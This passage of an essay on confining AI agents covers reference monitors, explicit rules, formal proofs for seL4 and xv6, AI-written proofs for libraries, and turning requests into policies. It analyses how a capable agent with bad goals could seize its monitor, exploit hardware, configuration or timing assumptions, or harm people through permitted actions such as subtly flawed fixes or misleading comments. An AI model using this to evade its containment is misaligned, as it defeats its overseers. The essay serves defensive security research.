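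Some of the reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, examined 34 of them and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. The ledger also leaves out what companies fix in their own products, where repairs can be much faster. Anthropic describes a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number of patches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

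A company can repair a monitor it wrote itself fairly quickly. But if the monitor relies on a dozen open-source components, the company may have to write its own fixes for their flaws or wait for other people's, and a capable agent could rediscover those flaws in the meantime.

### What explicit rules make possible

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that containment is hard to implement well, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services. But it gives three advantages of explicit rules over relying on a model's good behaviour. People can interpret the rules, so they can explain each refusal. They can analyse the rules and the enforcing software against a specification, instead of only testing known attacks. And they can tighten the rules without allowing anything that was previously excluded.

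The last advantage is that tightening the rules never allows a new action. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the rules allow. If Alice narrows it to $P' \subseteq P$, every action outside $P$ is also outside $P'$. For example, if the assistant couldn't send mail before she took away its permission to merge code, it still can't afterward. Training offers no such guarantee, because a model that has learned to resist one attack may have become more vulnerable to another.

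The paper makes its claim on the condition that the rules keep the same meaning and the enforcement stays correct and unchanged. Either part can fail in practice. If a rule forbids mail to "outsiders" and the company reclassifies its contractors as staff, the assistant can then write to them even though nobody edited the rule. Anthropic's fix for the leak through its own approved address narrowed what Cowork could send, but it required a second proxy, and that new code may have flaws of its own.

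None of this answers the objection by itself, because an agent that takes control of the monitor can ignore the rules, however tight they are. Only the second advantage, analysis, helps, because it might show that the monitor has no flaw for the agent to find.

### Proofs that cover every program

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that software meets an exact specification, with a computer checking the proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that controls access through capabilities. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code meets its specification, after about 20 person-years of work. Later proofs showed that the specified behaviour is secure in two ways.

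The integrity proof, from 2011, concerns changes. Suppose that the kernel runs on behalf of a program $s$, and the system goes from state $\sigma$ to state $\sigma'$. Simplified, the theorem is that for every object $x$,

$$\sigma'(x) \neq \sigma(x) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the policy allows } s \text{ to alter } x.$$

A companion result, *authority confinement*, shows that programs can't gain more authority than the policy allows by passing capabilities around. The 2013 information-flow proof concerns reading and establishes a form of Rushby's noninterference, in which a program learns nothing about another partition unless the policy permits the flow.

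These theorems cover every program that could run on the kernel, including one written by an agent far more capable than its designers. If Alice's assistant runs on seL4 and has only a read capability for her code, no sequence of instructions it could try will make the kernel change that code on its behalf. This is the $n = 0$ case, and it is the strongest answer to the objection. A more capable agent gains nothing by looking for flaws the theorems rule out, so it has to attack the assumptions instead:

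- *Hardware.* The processor has to behave as the proof's model of it does. Devices that can write to memory directly could bypass the kernel's checks, so the information-flow proof requires that they don't.
- *Configuration.* Somebody has to hand out the right capabilities at the start. If Alice gives the assistant a write capability by mistake, the kernel will correctly let it write. Authority confinement also requires that the policy doesn't let separate groups of programs pass capabilities to one another freely.
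- *Timing.* The information-flow proof assumes a fixed schedule for the partitions, and it leaves out timing channels.

A more recent proof removes some of these assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. Their processor model describes the steps within a single instruction and includes devices that write to memory directly. Their theorem is about the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. AI agents wrote much of the proof, and the project took 102 days.

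One of their results is close to what Alice wants. An xv6 user can run any unverified program in a sandbox, where it can modify files only through references to open files that it inherited. The program can still print anything on the screen, so it could mislead the user.

Unlike the seL4 proof, the xv6 proof doesn't yet cover leaks between programs. It also doesn't yet guarantee that every program keeps making progress. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing formal description of the processor. Bugs in such descriptions are a risk for every proof of this kind, because a kernel verified against a faulty description of the hardware may fail on the actual hardware.

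### Proofs for 123 libraries

Most software will never get 20 person-years of attention, or even 102 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. Their scope is therefore narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. Developers normally run such programs on millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude instead proved that each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory,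 and a computer that matches the project's model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude patched some of the libraries first, and failed to prove this for some other targets.

The guarantee excludes memory errors, a large class of flaws that attackers often use to take over programs, but it doesn't show that a library gives the right answers. A reference monitor that approved every request would never crash and could pass the same kind of proof.

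Nobody will read these proofs because they are so long, at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) and a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). People don't have to read them, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

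Even an AI model with bad goals could therefore write the proofs for the software that will confine it. It shouldn't write the specification, though, because the proof checker can't detect when a theorem is about the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications and models have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

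### Old components and new ones

Companies mostly confine agents with software that nobody has fully verified, and its record is uneven. Anthropic found that, across its products, the standard components held while its own additions failed. The standard components were *hypervisors*, which run virtual machines; gVisor, which stands between a container and the real operating system; and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a program may make to the kernel. According to Anthropic, these held because they had survived attacks by well-resourced adversaries since long before AI agents existed. The company had concentrated its review on the newer parts, but one of them still caused its most consequential incident.

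That part was the proxy whose loose rule let files out through an approved address, which suggests a second reason why custom components fail: their rules are new and little tested. Hypervisors all enforce much the same rule, that one machine may not touch another's memory, and thousands of organisations have tested it, whereas a proxy for a particular product enforces a rule that one company has just written.

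The same pattern appears outside Anthropic. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers found dozens of flaws, many still unfixed, in software built on the Model Context Protocol, which was introduced in November 2024 to connect agents to tools.

However, a component's age isn't enough to show that it can withstand a highly capable agent. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that some of Claude's findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, a remote-login program that experts have examined since 1999. Surviving decades of attacks by people is better evidence that a component can withstand people than that it can withstand an agent that can search longer and more thoroughly. Part of the standard components' good record may also be due to attackers choosing easier targets. If the custom proxy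 lets data out, for example, nobody needs to attack the hypervisor.

The size of the trusted computing base matters because less code usually means fewer flaws, and a small enough program can be proved correct. The xv6 kernel compiles to 8,725 instructions, while the system Anderson considered too big to analyse in 1972 had at least 200,000. Linux has roughly 40 million lines of source code. The xv6 proof needed about 240 lines for each line of code, and at that rate a proof for Linux would need about ten billion lines. AI may eventually write that much, but somebody would still have to specify what all the code should do.

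A more practical approach is to leave the large system outside the trusted computing base. For example, seL4 can run Linux as a guest, so a flaw in Linux exposes only what the guest could already reach. But Alice's assistant would still need a mail server and a code repository, and both enforce her rules with large amounts of software that she doesn't control.

### If the monitor never failed

Even if every component enforced its rules perfectly against an agent of any ability, the agent could still do harm with the actions it is allowed to take.

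Under the xv6 theorem, a user may overwrite the file that contains the shell, the program that reads typed commands. After that change, the kernel still protects itself exactly as proved, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about what appears on the screen, even after a restart. Enforcement worked correctly, because the user had permission to change the file.

Merging code is the same kind of action. Alice's monitor can check which files a change touches, whether the tests pass and whether a colleague has approved it, but not whether the change is good. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Even if such a procedure existed, Alice would first have to define "good".

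She could avoid the first difficulty by having her monitor refuse any change to the login code that doesn't come with a checked proof that the login page rejects wrong passwords. This would work even against a planner with bad goals, because the monitor checks the proof and doesn't have to trust the planner. Kleppmann would prefer such proofs to having people review AI-written code. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. A change that rejects every wrong password could also save the correct ones in a file that the whole team can read.

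For many permitted actions, such as summarising a contract, nobody can write down an exact property to prove in the first place.

### From a request to a rule

Perfect enforcement also requires the right rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for translating a request in ordinary language, $N$, into a formal policy, $P$. In every situation $s$ that can arise, and for every action $a$,

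$$P \text{ allows } a \text{ in } s \iff N \text{ allows } a \text{ in } s.$$

No program can check this directly, because it depends on what the person meant. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to fix small bugs but leave anything sensitive alone. A monitor would need a list of sensitive files, which Alice has never made. A file of test data may become sensitive tomorrow if a colleague pastes real customer records into it. "Small" could mean a change of a few lines, but changing one character can disable a password check.

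Researchers would first need to agree on definitions, such as what counts as sensitive and which websites are trusted. They would then need ways of writing requests and policies that are simple enough to compare reliably, and a limit on how far the policy can stray from the request as the task develops. The paper treats all of these as open problems. Most existing systems use a language model to translate the request into a policy and don't verify the result. The monitor enforces that policy exactly, even if it is wrong, so the model is in effect part of the trusted computing base.

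Rules also have to match what the monitor can observe. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks at certain points on the screen would mean very little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, since every click that affects a site eventually produces one. It is much easier to write a rule about a message that posts a comment, but the website's developers have to specify what the site's messages mean.

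If Alice adds a task halfway through, the system has to work out new permissions. It can clear the agent's context and rely on her words alone, which is secure but makes the agent forget what it has learned. If it keeps the context, text from strangers may be influencing the agent when the system sets the permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing policies in a language that software can analyze, so that it can calculate how each addition changes what the agent can do overall.

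### Broader tasks need broader permissions

Least privilege removes only the permissions that a task doesn't need. Let $N(t)$ be the permissions that task $t$ requires. An agent that has to be ready for any task in a set $T$, without stopping to ask for more, needs at least

$$\bigcup_{t \in T} N(t),$$

and adding tasks to $T$ can never make this smaller. The table shows how the harm that remains under perfect enforcement grows with the job.

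| Alice's request | Change permissions it needs | What a bad planner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on issue 745 that the work is done | one comment box | post a misleading comment |
| Propose a fix for issue 745 | a few files in a separate copy of the code | offer a subtly flawed fix that a reviewer may miss |
| Keep the project's outside software up to date | the list of packages, and merging | bring in a harmful package |
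| Keep the service running overnight | code, settings and servers | take the service down or weaken its security |

The first request leaves so little room for harm that the planner's goals hardly matter. With the last request, a good planner handling an emergency might need to do almost anything a bad planner would want to do. Alice could forbid the assistant to restart servers, but then it couldn't repair one that had frozen. Permissions that expire after each task would help if the night's work were a set of separate, predictable jobs, but she is delegating it because she doesn't know what will go wrong.

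More capable agents are likely to get broader jobs, since people are unlikely to leave a weak model in charge overnight. Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models gain ability and access. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. It expects to release models of similar ability more broadly once defenders have hardened critical systems and safeguards have matured.
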